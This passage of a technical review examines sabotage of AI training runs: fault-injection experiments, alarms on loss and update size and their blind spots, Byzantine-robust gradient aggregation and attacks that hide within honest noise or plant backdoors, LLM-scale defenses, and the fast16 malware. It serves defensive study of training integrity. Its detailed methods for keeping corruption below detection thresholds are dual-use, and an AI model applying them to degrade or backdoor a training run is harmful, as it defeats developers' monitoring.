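The experiments tested the alarm system on models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, introducing a fault about once every 100 steps that lasted one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the faults had raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.12. Healthy runs had reached the same loss 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so the faults wasted about a third of the training. When the system recomputed each flagged step, the loss returned to its healthy level, and the alarm slowed training by only about 1 percent.

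This is a good result for faults that cause sudden jumps, but the formula implies that the alarm would miss others. If the gradient norm does not rise, ΔG is zero and the limit becomes infinite, so the alarm can't go off at any sensitivity. An error present at every step may cause a jump only when it begins. Altenbernd and colleagues also turned the fault off during each recomputation, whereas an attacker who controlled the host could repeat the fault.

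### Small faults that did more damage than large ones

In *TrainSDC*, researchers at Zhejiang University and Huawei measured how much harm remains after an alarm goes off. They corrupted different parts of two small language models and recorded both the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end of training. Errors in most of the forward pass caused large rises that later faded, while errors in the attention mechanism's queries and keys caused small rises but the most lasting harm.

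Queries and keys determine the attention weights, which always sum to 1, so an error in the queries or keys can change the size of later values only by a limited amount. But the model still attends to the wrong words and learns from the result. Monitoring the size of the loss or of intermediate values is therefore a poor way to detect these errors.

The researchers next tested several alarms on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained from random weights. Each run had 813 faults, about one per step on average, and each fault flipped bits in either 10 or 100,000 values. The table gives the rise in perplexity on text the models had not seen.

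| Protection | Llama, 10 values | Llama, 100,000 values | Qwen, 10 values | Qwen, 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | Training failed | 5.43 | Training failed |
| Alarm for loss spikes | 4.03 | 27.6 | 5.24 | 36.3 |
| Alarm for invalid numbers | 4.04 | 28.6 | 5.43 | 36.9 |
| Alarm for update size | 2.49 | 1.25 | 3.24 | 1.14 |
| *TrainSDC*'s own protection | About 0 | 0.17 | About 0 | 0.18 |

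With 10 corrupted values, the first two alarms were almost useless. The loss ended about 0.02 higher than in a healthy run, which raises perplexity by about 2 percent, and hardly any of the damage set off a loss-spike alarm.

With the update-size alarm, which follows Altenbernd and colleagues' method, corrupting 10 values did two to three times as much lasting damage as corrupting 100,000. Presumably the larger faults caused jumps that triggered a recomputation, while many of the smaller ones went undetected. An attacker facing this alarm would do better with the smaller faults, even though the larger ones are far more destructive without monitoring.

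*TrainSDC*'s protection almost eliminated the damage and slowed training by 1.65 percent on Llama and 6.76 percent on Qwen. It computes queries and keys twice, compares changes in the size of other values across replicas, and multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass. The multiplication changes how numbers are stored, so a random bit flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it. The system divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update, so the optimizer receives the correct values.

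In the 10-value tests, this scaling provided most of the protection. On its own, it cut the rise in perplexity from 4.04 to 0.07 on Llama and from 5.43 to 0.25 on Qwen. But it protects against random bit flips, and someone who controlled the software could write in any value. Most of the measured protection against small faults would therefore not apply against such an attacker.

### Can an error be small enough to hide and still matter?

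Large errors trigger alarms, and small ones may do nothing because later training corrects them, so an attacker may find it hard to degrade a model quietly. The results so far support this. Most of *LLM-PRISM*'s runs ended unchanged, and Ma and colleagues' faulty machines mostly produced models as good as those from healthy machines. When Altenbernd and colleagues introduced a fault in one step out of 1,000, the 60-million-parameter model's loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30, the same as without faults. A fault at every step raised it to 7.38.

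But accidental errors tend to push the model in different directions and partly cancel out, whereas a saboteur could choose errors that all push the same way. If an error of size e pushes a parameter in a random direction at each of 10,000 steps, the total push is typically about 100e, because the sum of random pushes grows with the square root of their number. If every push is in the same direction, the total is 10,000e.

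Gradient descent limits the damage from a constant error in the gradient. Suppose the loss for one parameter w is ½hw², where h is the curvature, so the best value of w is 0. The correct gradient is hw. If an attacker adds a constant b to it, ordinary gradient descent settles where hw + b = 0, or w = −b/h. The loss is then b²/(2h) above its minimum. With h = 1 and b = 0.1, the excess is 0.005. If the attacker instead adds +0.1 or −0.1 at each step with equal probability, the errors average to zero, and a small learning rate keeps w close to 0.

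In this simple model, a steady error does lasting harm, while a random error of the same size does very little. But halving the error cuts the harm to a quarter, so an attacker who has to keep errors small can do much less damage. If the error stops, training moves the parameter back towards its best value. Real models have many interacting parameters and optimizers that rescale the gradient, so the numbers would differ, and some damage may not reverse.

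*LLM-PRISM*'s faults were persistent but not steady in this sense. *LLM-PRISM* kept the same GPU faulty throughout a run but drew the affected layer, calculation and bit pattern afresh each time. That is realistic for a defective chip, which works on different parts of the model from moment to moment. The harmless median result, even with faults at every step, is therefore weak evidence about errors that always push the same way.

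Comparing *LLM-PRISM* with Altenbernd and colleagues' longer experiment suggests how much choosing the error can increase the damage. In *LLM-PRISM*, faults in one step out of 100 had no measurable effect, while in the longer experiment, faults starting about that often set training back by a third. Altenbernd and colleagues had restricted their faults to the calculations where earlier tests found the most damage, and to bits that had a large effect but rarely produced invalid numbers. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, each fault in the longer experiment could last up to five steps, and a single GPU did all the training. The researchers also chose faults for the damage they did and did not try to avoid the update-size alarm, which caught enough of them to restore the loss.

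Finished models show a similar contrast between random and selected errors. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials that flipped random bits in the stored weights of a 125-million-parameter model. Most left the model close to normal, but 26 raised its perplexity above 100. In representative failures, flipping a single bit was enough to cause the collapse. Random errors hit such bits only occasionally, but someone with access to the weights could look for them. However, a collapse is easy to notice, and training would keep changing the weights, so this is evidence about how much damage selected errors can do, not about whether they could be concealed.

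An attacker may also avoid the conflict by targeting a narrow ability, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. If one-thousandth of the training text depends on a certain skill, and sabotage raises the loss on that text by 1, nearly tripling its perplexity, the overall loss rises by only 0.001. A normal overall loss is therefore not good evidence that every ability is intact. However, none of these experiments shows that corrupted calculations can damage one skill so precisely, and tampering with the data might be an easier way to do it.

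The experiments were small, so the balance in large runs remains uncertain. An attacker would need to control eight replicas out of 128, or the software they all share, to contribute the same fraction of the averaged gradient as *LLM-PRISM*'s one faulty GPU out of 16. Lei and colleagues show clear spikes in the loss and gradient norm from a single incident in a job with around 10,000 GPUs, so dilution doesn't always hide an accidental fault. All the simulated faults affected one device at a time, so the experiments don't show what several coordinated faults could do. Theoretical work on dishonest workers is more relevant to that question because it considers worst-case gradients.

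### How much damage ordinary variation could hide

If healthy runs vary by up to 1 percent in perplexity, as in *LLM-PRISM*, a developer can't treat a 1 percent rise as evidence of sabotage. For a perplexity of 28.54, that would be a rise to 28.83, or about 0.01 in the loss. If the run would otherwise have finished 1 percent better than expected, an attacker could make it almost 2 percent worse and still leave it within the normal range.

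Even a 0.01 difference in loss may represent a lot of computing. Suppose that using ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 0.2. A run that ends with a loss 0.01 higher than a healthy run then matches a healthy run that used 10^(−0.01/0.2), or 89 percent, as much computation, so the attacker has wasted 11 percent. Returns usually diminish as models get larger. If ten times the computation lowers the loss by only 0.1, the same 0.01 difference means 21 percent was wasted.

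Other experiments found much less variation. Altenbernd and colleagues report that the loss varied by 0.001 to 0.002 between healthy runs with different random starting points. In *TrainSDC*, healthy runs that continued from the same checkpoint ended with losses less than 0.0005 apart. The table shows the effect of a shortfall of each size under the two assumptions above.

| Healthy runs compared | Variation in loss | Variation in perplexity | Waste if 10× computation lowers loss by 0.2 | Waste if it lowers loss by 0.1 |
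|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete runs in *LLM-PRISM* | 0.01 | 1% | 11% | 21% |
| Runs with different starting points | 0.002 | 0.2% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Runs from the same checkpoint | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 0.6% | 1% |

These figures are rough because the experiments used different models and measured variation differently, but they suggest that the choice of comparison matters more than how closely anyone watches the curve. A developer who compares the run with another that shares its data and starting point can notice a shortfall many times smaller than a developer with only a general expectation could.

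### Forecasts, held-out tests and clean branches

Developers usually use a scaling law to predict the final loss of a single large run. They train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to their final losses and extend it to the planned amount of computation. A run that ends above the curve may have a problem, even if its loss never spiked. This comparison could expose the silent degradation in *LLM-PRISM*, where the loss looked smooth but settled too high.

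A forecast can't be more precise than the variation between healthy runs, and will often be less precise because the large run lies beyond the data used to fit the curve. Developers may also change the data, batch size or learning rate during a run, which could innocently explain a shortfall. None of the experiments here tested a scaling law as an alarm, so they provide no detection rate to compare with the 16 percent for loss monitoring. The forecast would be most useful if engineers recorded a prediction for each stage of the run in advance, so that they could not adjust their expectations to fit disappointing results.

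An attacker could also corrupt the forecast. If the smaller models were trained with the same altered software, they might be damaged in similar ways, and the curve would predict a worse result for the large run. Training at least some of the smaller models on separate software and machines would reduce this risk.

Held-out tests measure abilities on questions that the developer has kept out of training. *LLM-PRISM* reported a drop in test scores while perplexity stayed near normal, which is a good reason to run these tests throughout training. They are also the most direct way to look for narrow damage, but their scores are noisy. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent has a 95 percent chance of scoring between about 77.5 and 82.5 percent. In Ma and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, changing only the order of the data moved the healthy model's score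 on the science test from 83.8 to 86.3 percent.

Using more test questions would reduce the sampling noise, but not the differences between healthy training runs. An attacker who knows what the tests cover could also try to damage other abilities. Keeping some tests secret from the people who run the training would make that harder, much as a secret random vector makes an arithmetic check harder to evade.

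For a closer comparison, the developer can train a clean branch by loading a checkpoint on trusted machines and training on the same data as the main run for a while, then compare the two losses. In *TrainSDC*, the small 10-value faults raised the final loss by about 40 times the variation between healthy runs from the same checkpoint, although the researchers measured that variation on different models. A branch could therefore reveal damage that a loss-spike alarm almost entirely missed.

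Very slow sabotage could still escape detection. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the final loss by 0.01 over 100,000 steps, and the damage builds up evenly. An 800-step branch would differ from the main run by only 0.00008, about a sixth of the normal variation in *TrainSDC*. The branch would need to run for 5,000 steps, or 5 percent of the run, before the difference reached 0.0005, and normal variation might also grow over that time.

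Deterministic training would let the developer compare bits instead, as in a replay. But if the trusted machines run separately written software that rounds differently, the loss may be the only practical thing to compare. A branch run on those machines could catch altered software that affects every replica, if the damage builds up quickly enough to exceed the normal variation in loss.

The branch also has to start from an undamaged checkpoint. Otherwise both runs begin with the same damage, and comparing them shows only damage that occurred after the checkpoint.

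## Theory and experiments on dishonest workers in gradient averaging

Researchers studying how to combine gradients when some workers are Byzantine have assumed a deliberate attacker from the start. They usually assume that the corrupt workers can see every honest gradient, know the combining rule and agree on what to send. Most of the experiments use small image classifiers. Much of the later work concerns federated learning, in which separate organizations or phones train on private data and send only their updates to a central server.

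### How one worker controls an average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine worker can force any weighted average of gradients to equal whatever the attacker chooses. If each worker i sends Vᵢ with weight λᵢ, and the attacker controls worker n and wants the result U, that worker sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ,

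and the honest terms cancel.

Suppose four honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3 for one parameter, and the attacker wants an average of −1 so that the parameter moves the wrong way. The attacker can get this by sending −8.9 from a fifth worker. With 128 replicas and honest gradients near 1, the attacker would need to send about −255. An alarm on the averaged gradient's norm would not go off, because −1 and 1 have the same magnitude. But the loss would soon rise, because every update would move the parameter the wrong way. A plain average therefore doesn't limit the damage one worker can do, although an attacker who exploits this fully will be noticed.

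### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits each worker's influence. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, treats each worker's whole gradient as one point. If up to f of the n workers may be corrupt, Krum adds up the squared distances from each gradient to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It then uses only the gradient with the lowest total.

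In the example above, the median is 0.9, and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end is 0.87. Krum also gives 0.9. The honest workers' average is 0.975, so all three rules reduce a very large error to a small one.

Krum's guarantee rests on three assumptions about the honest gradients and one about the number of attackers. The honest gradients have to be independent draws from the same distribution and correct on average, and their noise has to be small compared with the true gradient. The number of corrupt workers must satisfy 2f + 2 < n, which is slightly stricter than an honest majority. If N is the typical distance between one worker's gradient and the true gradient g, the noise condition is ηN < ‖g‖, where

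η² = 2 [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ].

For 50 workers with 12 corrupt, η is about 23.6, so each worker's gradient has to be accurate to within about 4 percent. Noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so a worker whose noise is as large as the gradient would need a batch about 560 times larger to meet the condition. The true gradient also shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so a run may satisfy the condition early and lose the guarantee later.

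For the median and trimmed mean, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) assumes that all the data comes independently from one distribution and that the machines hold equal shares. A data center fits these assumptions better than a federation of hospitals or phones, because one operator can shuffle a single dataset and divide it among the replicas. All these rules also need an honest majority. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts Krum to tolerate any number of corrupt workers below half, the most any rule can tolerate.

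### A large error in one coordinate

Krum scores gradients by their total distance from one another. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, observed that many small differences can produce the same total distance as a single huge one. Suppose a model has a million parameters and an honest gradient is typically off by 0.01 in each. Its total distance from the true gradient is 0.01 × √1,000,000, or 10. An attacker can send a gradient at the same distance by taking the true gradient and changing one coordinate by 10, a thousand times the typical error.

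This freedom grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of parameters, which is about 636,000 for a model of Llama 3's size (405 billion parameters). The median and trimmed mean don't have this weakness, because they are calculated for each parameter separately.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier of handwritten digits with 57 workers, 27 of them corrupt. The attack lasted only the first 50 training steps, but with Krum the classifier was still useless 950 steps later. The one-parameter model of steady errors, in which training repairs the damage once the error stops, therefore underestimates the damage from some attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, accuracy with Krum was 33 percent lower when 18 of 39 workers were corrupt. A developer would notice failures as large as those in these two experiments.

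Their remedy, Bulyan, uses a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a set of gradients, then, for each parameter, averages the selected values closest to their median. With 9 of 39 workers corrupt, it performed as well as averaging only the honest gradients. However, it tolerates fewer corrupt workers than Krum alone, because it needs at least 4f + 3 workers to handle f corrupt ones, which limits the corrupt share to slightly less than a quarter.

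### A small error in every coordinate

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, instead hid their errors within the normal variation among honest workers. For each parameter, the corrupt workers all send μ + zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest workers' values and z is small enough that the result looks ordinary. The attacker does not need to see the honest gradients, because the corrupt workers can estimate μ and σ from their own data.

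The bound on z comes from asking when the corrupt value becomes the median. With n workers, m of them corrupt, the attacker needs s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m honest workers to lie even further out. In the published form of the bound, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, also use, the largest safe z satisfies

Φ(z) < (n − m − s) / (n − m),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

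With 50 workers, 12 of them corrupt, a majority is 26, so s, the number of honest workers needed to complete the majority, is 14. The other 24 of the 38 honest workers may lie below the corrupt value, and that fraction, 0.632, corresponds to a z of about 0.34. The attacker can therefore expect to move the median by about a third of a standard deviation.

An early preprint of *A Little Is Enough* has a different formula, with (n − s)/n on the right, which gives 0.58 for the same case. That value is too high because the formula counts the corrupt workers as part of the honest distribution. At 0.58 standard deviations, only about 11 of the 38 honest workers would lie further out, and together with the 12 corrupt ones they would fall about three short of a majority.

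Here σ is the noise in one worker's gradient, and averaging 50 honest workers would reduce that noise to 0.14σ. The attack shifts the median by 0.34σ, more than twice the random error of an honest average, and it can push in the same direction at every step. Under plain averaging, the same 12 workers would move the result by only 12/50 of 0.34σ, or 0.08σ. The median protects against −8.9, but this attack moves it about four times as far as it would move a plain average.

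The preprint's experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same reversal. The model had about a million parameters and was 59.6 percent accurate without any attack. In one test, the attackers tried to ruin the model, and in another they tried to plant a backdoor that would give any picture with a bright square in one corner a label of their choice.

| Rule | Accuracy lost when attackers try to ruin the model | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary pictures with the backdoor |
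|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

The losses in the second column must be relative to the original accuracy, since a model at 59.6 percent cannot lose 66 points. They are now mainly of historical interest. They also overstate what a hidden attack could do, because Baruch and colleagues corrupted 20 percent of 51 workers and shifted each parameter by a full standard deviation, while the published bound allows about 0.3. *A Little Is Enough* gives a rough guide to the effect of smaller shifts. Moving every worker's parameters by half a standard deviation lowered accuracy from 59.6 to 28.4 percent on CIFAR-10 but only from 96.1 to 89 percent on handwritten digits. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the shift given by the formula was ineffective when the workers were a few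 large institutions, so it used a value above one, set by hand.

The backdoor test is more relevant to quiet sabotage because its shifts were at most 0.2 standard deviations, inside the bound. On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked almost every time under all three robust rules, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one point. This shows, at least for a small classifier, that corrupted updates can change a narrow behavior and leave the overall score almost intact, which none of the fault-injection experiments had shown. But planting a new response may be easier than removing an existing skill. The loss of four to eight points on CIFAR-10 would also be hard to overlook in a run with a good forecast.

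With plain averaging, the backdoor mostly failed at that setting, succeeding 36.9 percent of the time on digits and 7.3 percent on CIFAR-10. When Baruch and colleagues allowed larger shifts under the same averaging, the backdoor worked every time on digits, and the model still classified 95.6 percent of ordinary pictures correctly.

### A short distance in the wrong direction

Most early guarantees limit the distance between the combined gradient and the true one. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that the loss falls only if the combined gradient points at least partly the same way as the true gradient, meaning that their inner product is positive. When the true gradient is small, a vector can be very close to it and still point the opposite way.

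They illustrate this with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two corrupt ones, −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1. As intended, the median doesn't depend on how extreme the corrupt values are, but its sign is still opposite to that of the honest average, so the parameter moves the wrong way.

The same thing can happen with 25 workers. If 12 are corrupt and all send very low values, the median becomes the lowest of the 13 honest values. Xie and colleagues proved that the median's expected value has the wrong sign once the true gradient falls below σ/√12, or about 0.29 standard deviations, in every coordinate. Gradients shrink during training, so a run that starts out safe eventually becomes vulnerable.

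Krum fails for another reason. Suppose 11 of 25 workers are corrupt and all send the same small vector pointing the wrong way. Krum scores each gradient by its distances to its 12 nearest neighbours. A corrupt gradient has ten identical copies at distance zero, so only two honest gradients add anything to its score. Honest gradients differ from one another because each worker uses different data, so they score worse, and Krum selects a corrupt gradient.

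Xie and colleagues proved these results under the strong assumption that nearly half the workers are corrupt. The results still show that unusually close agreement among workers, which Krum selects for, can be a warning sign.

### Defenses that remember

Karimireddy and colleagues found that rules like the median can fail even when nobody is attacking, so adopting one could itself harm the model. If each honest gradient is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the true average is 0, but the median of an odd number of gradients is always +1 or −1. In another example, rare large values pull the mean up to 1.5 while the median stays near 1.26, however many workers there are. They warn that such lopsided distributions are typical of language tasks. When half of a digit dataset belonged to one class, a quarter to the next and so on, models trained with the median or Krum learned only the two most common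 classes.

They also proved that a rule must use information from past steps to reach the optimum under attack. An attacker can always prevent this if the rule would give the same result even if the workers swapped names at every step, as is true of the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. The remaining loss is at least of order δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of corrupt workers and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The error an attacker adds at each step is too small to tell apart from the noise, but these errors add up over many steps while the noise cancels.

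Their defense has two parts. With worker momentum, each worker sends a running average of its gradients,

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁,

instead of the latest gradient. Random noise shrinks in this average, but a steady error doesn't. With β = 0.99, the noise falls to about 0.07σ. A steady shift of 0.34σ then stands out by almost five standard deviations, where before it was well inside the normal range.

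The second part, centered clipping, starts from the previous step's result v and limits how far each worker can move it:

new v = v + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

In the earlier example, five workers sent 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and −8.9. If v is 1.0 and the limit τ is 0.5, the honest workers' values differ from v by −0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0.3. The attacker's value differs by −9.9, which the rule cuts to −0.5. The rule adds the average of these differences to v, which gives 1.0 − 0.6/5, or 0.88. Unlike Krum, the rule uses every worker's contribution, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of workers.

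On CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally improved all the rules that Karimireddy and colleagues tried. Centered clipping came close to the accuracy of a run without attackers, against the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough* and the reversed gradients of *Fall of Empires*. The proof is weaker than the experiments because it covers only up to 10 percent corrupt workers and its error limit includes a factor of 4,000, which they did not try to reduce.

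*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports another defense that uses history. The defense recovered full accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the small-shift attack, with 4 of 10 workers corrupt and with 24 of 50.

An attacker can adapt to momentum by hiding within the smaller spread of the honest workers' momentum vectors. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) tests its defense against this version of the attack. With β = 0.99, the shift the attacker can hide falls about 14-fold, from 0.34σ to about 0.024σ, where σ is the spread of the original noise, but it does not fall to zero. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) introduced an attack designed to defeat centered clipping soon after that rule appeared.

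The problem is harder when workers have different data, because honest workers' gradients then differ for legitimate reasons. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proposed putting workers into small random groups, averaging the gradients within each group, and applying a robust rule to the group averages, which differ less than the individual gradients. But one corrupt worker can corrupt its whole group's average, as *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out. If 12 of 50 workers are corrupt, groups of two could leave 12 of 25 averages corrupt, and groups of three could give the attacker a majority.

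### Limits that no rule can beat

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee an expected squared error smaller than about δρ², where δ is the fraction of workers that are dishonest and ρ² is the average squared distance between two honest gradients. The server cannot distinguish an attacker's gradient from an honest one computed on unusual data, so it risks keeping a bad gradient or discarding a good one. If more than half the workers are dishonest, the possible error has no limit.

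Corrupt workers limit the benefit of adding honest machines. In one analysis of training with momentum, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy is proportional to 1/n + δ, ignoring constants, where n is the number of workers and δ is the corrupt share. Adding workers shrinks the first term, but the second depends only on the corrupt share. With 12 corrupt workers out of 50, the sum rises from 0.02 to 0.26, so training takes 13 times as many steps. One corrupt replica among 128 doubles the number of steps. These are worst-case figures, and a real attack might slow training much less.

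Memory also helps only if the same workers stay corrupt. If the attacker can choose a different set at every step, the lower bound for forgetful rules applies to every method. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) studies workers that switch between honest and corrupt behavior, and notes that a worker's earlier misbehavior can still affect a history-based rule after the worker turns honest.

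### Recent work on language models

*Go With The Flow* (2025), a study of decentralized training on unreliable machines, called research on training large language models with Byzantine nodes "non-existent". Two papers from 2026 begin to address the topic.

In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) studied pipeline parallelism across untrusted machines. Robust averaging of gradients cannot protect the results that one stage passes to the next. Their system puts trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the values that pass through it and flags workers whose values deviate too far from that average. They trained a 600-million-parameter model on 128 workers. A quarter of the workers in each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of those attacked at any one time.

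The system caught almost all the attacks on values passed forward, but none of the sign-flipping attacks on gradients passed backward. The final loss was 3.99 when the attackers flipped 1 percent of the signs and 3.94 when they flipped 30 percent, compared with 3.82 in a healthy run. Sign flips leave the size of every number unchanged, and backward gradients probably vary so much around zero that their signs carry little information about which workers are honest.

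Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that attacks that escape detection have a negligible effect on training. That is fair in comparison with the most conspicuous attacks, which drove the loss above 10. But a rise of 0.17 in the loss increases perplexity by 19 percent and is at least 17 times the variation between healthy runs in the fault-injection experiments. A saboteur would consider that much damage a success. A developer with a reasonable forecast of the loss should notice the rise, even though the verifiers did not.

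Another experiment tested an attacker who copies the verifier's running average and drifts slowly away from it. The system caught this attack every time. Without verification, the attack raised the loss to 7.8. It was still destructive, so the result does not show what happens when an attacker accepts less damage to stay hidden. The method also needs an honest majority in each stage, honest first and last stages, and 1,000 initial steps without an attack.

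*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) studies a problem that closely resembles hidden sabotage. Clients put a statistical watermark into their data so they can later prove that someone trained a model on it. The server tries to remove the watermark with RandEigen, which Huang and colleagues consider the strongest robust rule that is practical for language models. Other rules with similar guarantees need too much computation at this scale, and watermarks survived them.

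RandEigen, which compares updates along random directions and removes outliers, erased most existing watermarks. Shrinking an update to satisfy the theoretical limit is not enough to evade it, because the update may still point in an unusual direction. Huang and colleagues instead shaped their updates to resemble those of clean clients in both size and direction. The signal in each round was tiny, but it accumulated over training. With 13.3 percent of the data watermarked, the chance of a signal this strong appearing in a model that had not trained on the watermarked data was about 5 in 100 billion.

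This result shows that a small, consistent bias in the updates can get past the best practical rule and have a lasting effect on a language model. The rule did remove most of the updates carrying ordinary watermarks, which were not designed to evade it. Because a watermark is designed to do no harm, the result is not evidence that a saboteur could damage a model in the same way.

*Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) found that the small-shift attack from 2019 still degrades Krum, one of the oldest aggregation rules. The paper does not claim that its own defense protects against fully adaptive attackers.

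### What carries over to a data center

Companies that train large models usually take the plain average of the gradients. An all-reduce adds the replicas' gradients together in transit, so no machine normally holds all of them separately. A robust rule would therefore require a different communication step. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one gradient takes up 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and the gradients from 128 replicas take up about 104 terabytes. Krum would use one of these gradients and discard the other 127.

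Plain averaging is less risky in this setting than the theory suggests. An attacker who controls one replica out of 128 has to choose between a large error, which other alarms may catch, and a small one, which averaging dilutes. If the replica's gradient is off by one standard deviation (σ), the average moves by σ/128, about a tenth of its ordinary noise. Over many steps, the noise partly cancels, while an error that keeps the same direction adds up. The accumulated error is as large as the accumulated noise after 128 steps and ten times larger after 12,800. Whether this harms the model depends on how strongly training counteracts the error, and the proofs do not establish that for real language models.

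The theory's "worker" also corresponds to a whole replica, not to one machine. If a replica has 128 GPUs with eight in each server, it spans 16 servers, and any one of them can corrupt its gradient. In a run with 2,048 servers, an attacker who controls one server in each of 64 replicas, or 3 percent of all servers, can corrupt half the replicas and defeat every robust rule. Bulyan would lose its guarantee at 32 such servers.

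Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server that combines the gradients is reliable. In sharded training, each device does this for its own slice of the parameters, so a compromised host can send out a wrong update no matter how good the rule for combining gradients is.

The theory does not cover an attacker who alters shared software. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume an attacker who can see everything but cannot change the state of the system or impersonate other workers. Someone who controls the training framework can do both. Every replica is then corrupt, so there is no honest majority, and the attacker can also replace the robust rule itself.

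Yet a data center has a large advantage over the federations considered in most of this research, because its operator owns the data. In a federation, the server cannot tell whether an odd gradient comes from a dishonest worker or from odd data, and all the attacks that hide in the natural spread of gradients depend on this. If training is deterministic, a data center can replay the batch on an honest machine, which would expose a shift of 0.34 standard deviations as surely as one of 100. Karimireddy and colleagues similarly note that coding schemes, which give several workers overlapping data so that errors can be corrected, suit an operator who controls all the workers.

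The statistical methods could still help decide which batches to replay. Replicas that receive shuffled data should agree in the long run, so an operator could track how far each replica's gradient lies from the average of the others, perhaps along a few random directions as RandEigen does. Averaged over T steps, the random error in that measurement falls to about σ/√T. A steady shift of 0.34σ would exceed three times the random error after about 78 steps. If the attacker instead rotated the same shift among ten compromised replicas, each would be shifted only a tenth of the time, and detection would take about 7,800 steps. Since a replay can confirm or rule out each suspicion, the operator could set a low alarm threshold and accept many false positives.

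## Recorded sabotage and demonstrated hardware attacks

Public records of deliberate interference with large calculations are scarce, and the closest match to sabotage by silent corruption comes from outside AI. In April 2026, SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, described fast16, software from 2005 that made engineering programs calculate wrong results. Its analysis, *fast16* (2026), calls this the first operation of its kind. Hendrycks and colleagues compare sabotage of training to Stuxnet, which damaged machinery, but fast16 is a closer comparison because it only changed numbers.

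### How fast16 could give a whole facility the same wrong answer

The central part of fast16 was a driver, a program that runs inside the operating system with full access to the machine. When Windows loaded certain engineering programs, the driver changed some of their instructions on the way from the disk to memory. It used 101 rules to find the places to change. Most of the changes only redirected the program, as malware often does, but one inserted block used floating-point arithmetic to scale the values in three internal arrays, which made the program's results wrong in a controlled way.

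The processor worked correctly throughout. It carried out instructions that someone had altered, so a hardware test would have passed.

Another part of fast16 copied the software to other Windows machines on the same network, using weak or default administrator passwords. Suppose an engineer doubts a computed pressure of 90, where the true answer is 100. Repeating the run on the same computer gives 90 again, and so does running it on a colleague's computer, because fast16 has altered the program there too. Because of this common-mode corruption, every check inside the building makes the wrong answer look more certain. Similarly, SDCHunter finds no mismatch when all its replicas share an error.

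SentinelLABS writes that verifying the calculations on a separate system would foil this kind of sabotage. A machine without fast16 would give 100, and a 10 percent difference is too large to be rounding error. But a second machine on the same network with the same protections might well have received the driver too, so using a different computer is not enough.

The driver changed programs only in memory and left the files on disk unchanged. An engineer could therefore have copied a program to a clean machine and obtained correct results. If the attackers had altered the files instead, the copy would have contained the error too. An AI developer who repeats training steps on clean machines, but installs the usual software package on them, would therefore catch tampering like fast16's but miss tampering with the package. Comparing installed files with their original hashes would expose an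 altered package but could miss a change that exists only in memory.

### What the code contains and what analysts infer

SentinelLABS could not identify all the programs that fast16 was meant to alter. When its researchers ran the rules against a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The strongest matches were three engineering and physical simulation programs, including LS-DYNA, which engineers use for crash tests and similar problems. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, as targets.

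Symantec also found that the alterations take effect only in full-scale simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material passes a density that uranium reaches only inside an imploding nuclear weapon. Above that density, the code gradually reduces stress or pressure values. In one version, by Symantec's description, the reduction is linear and reaches about 10 percent when the density is 10 percent above the threshold.

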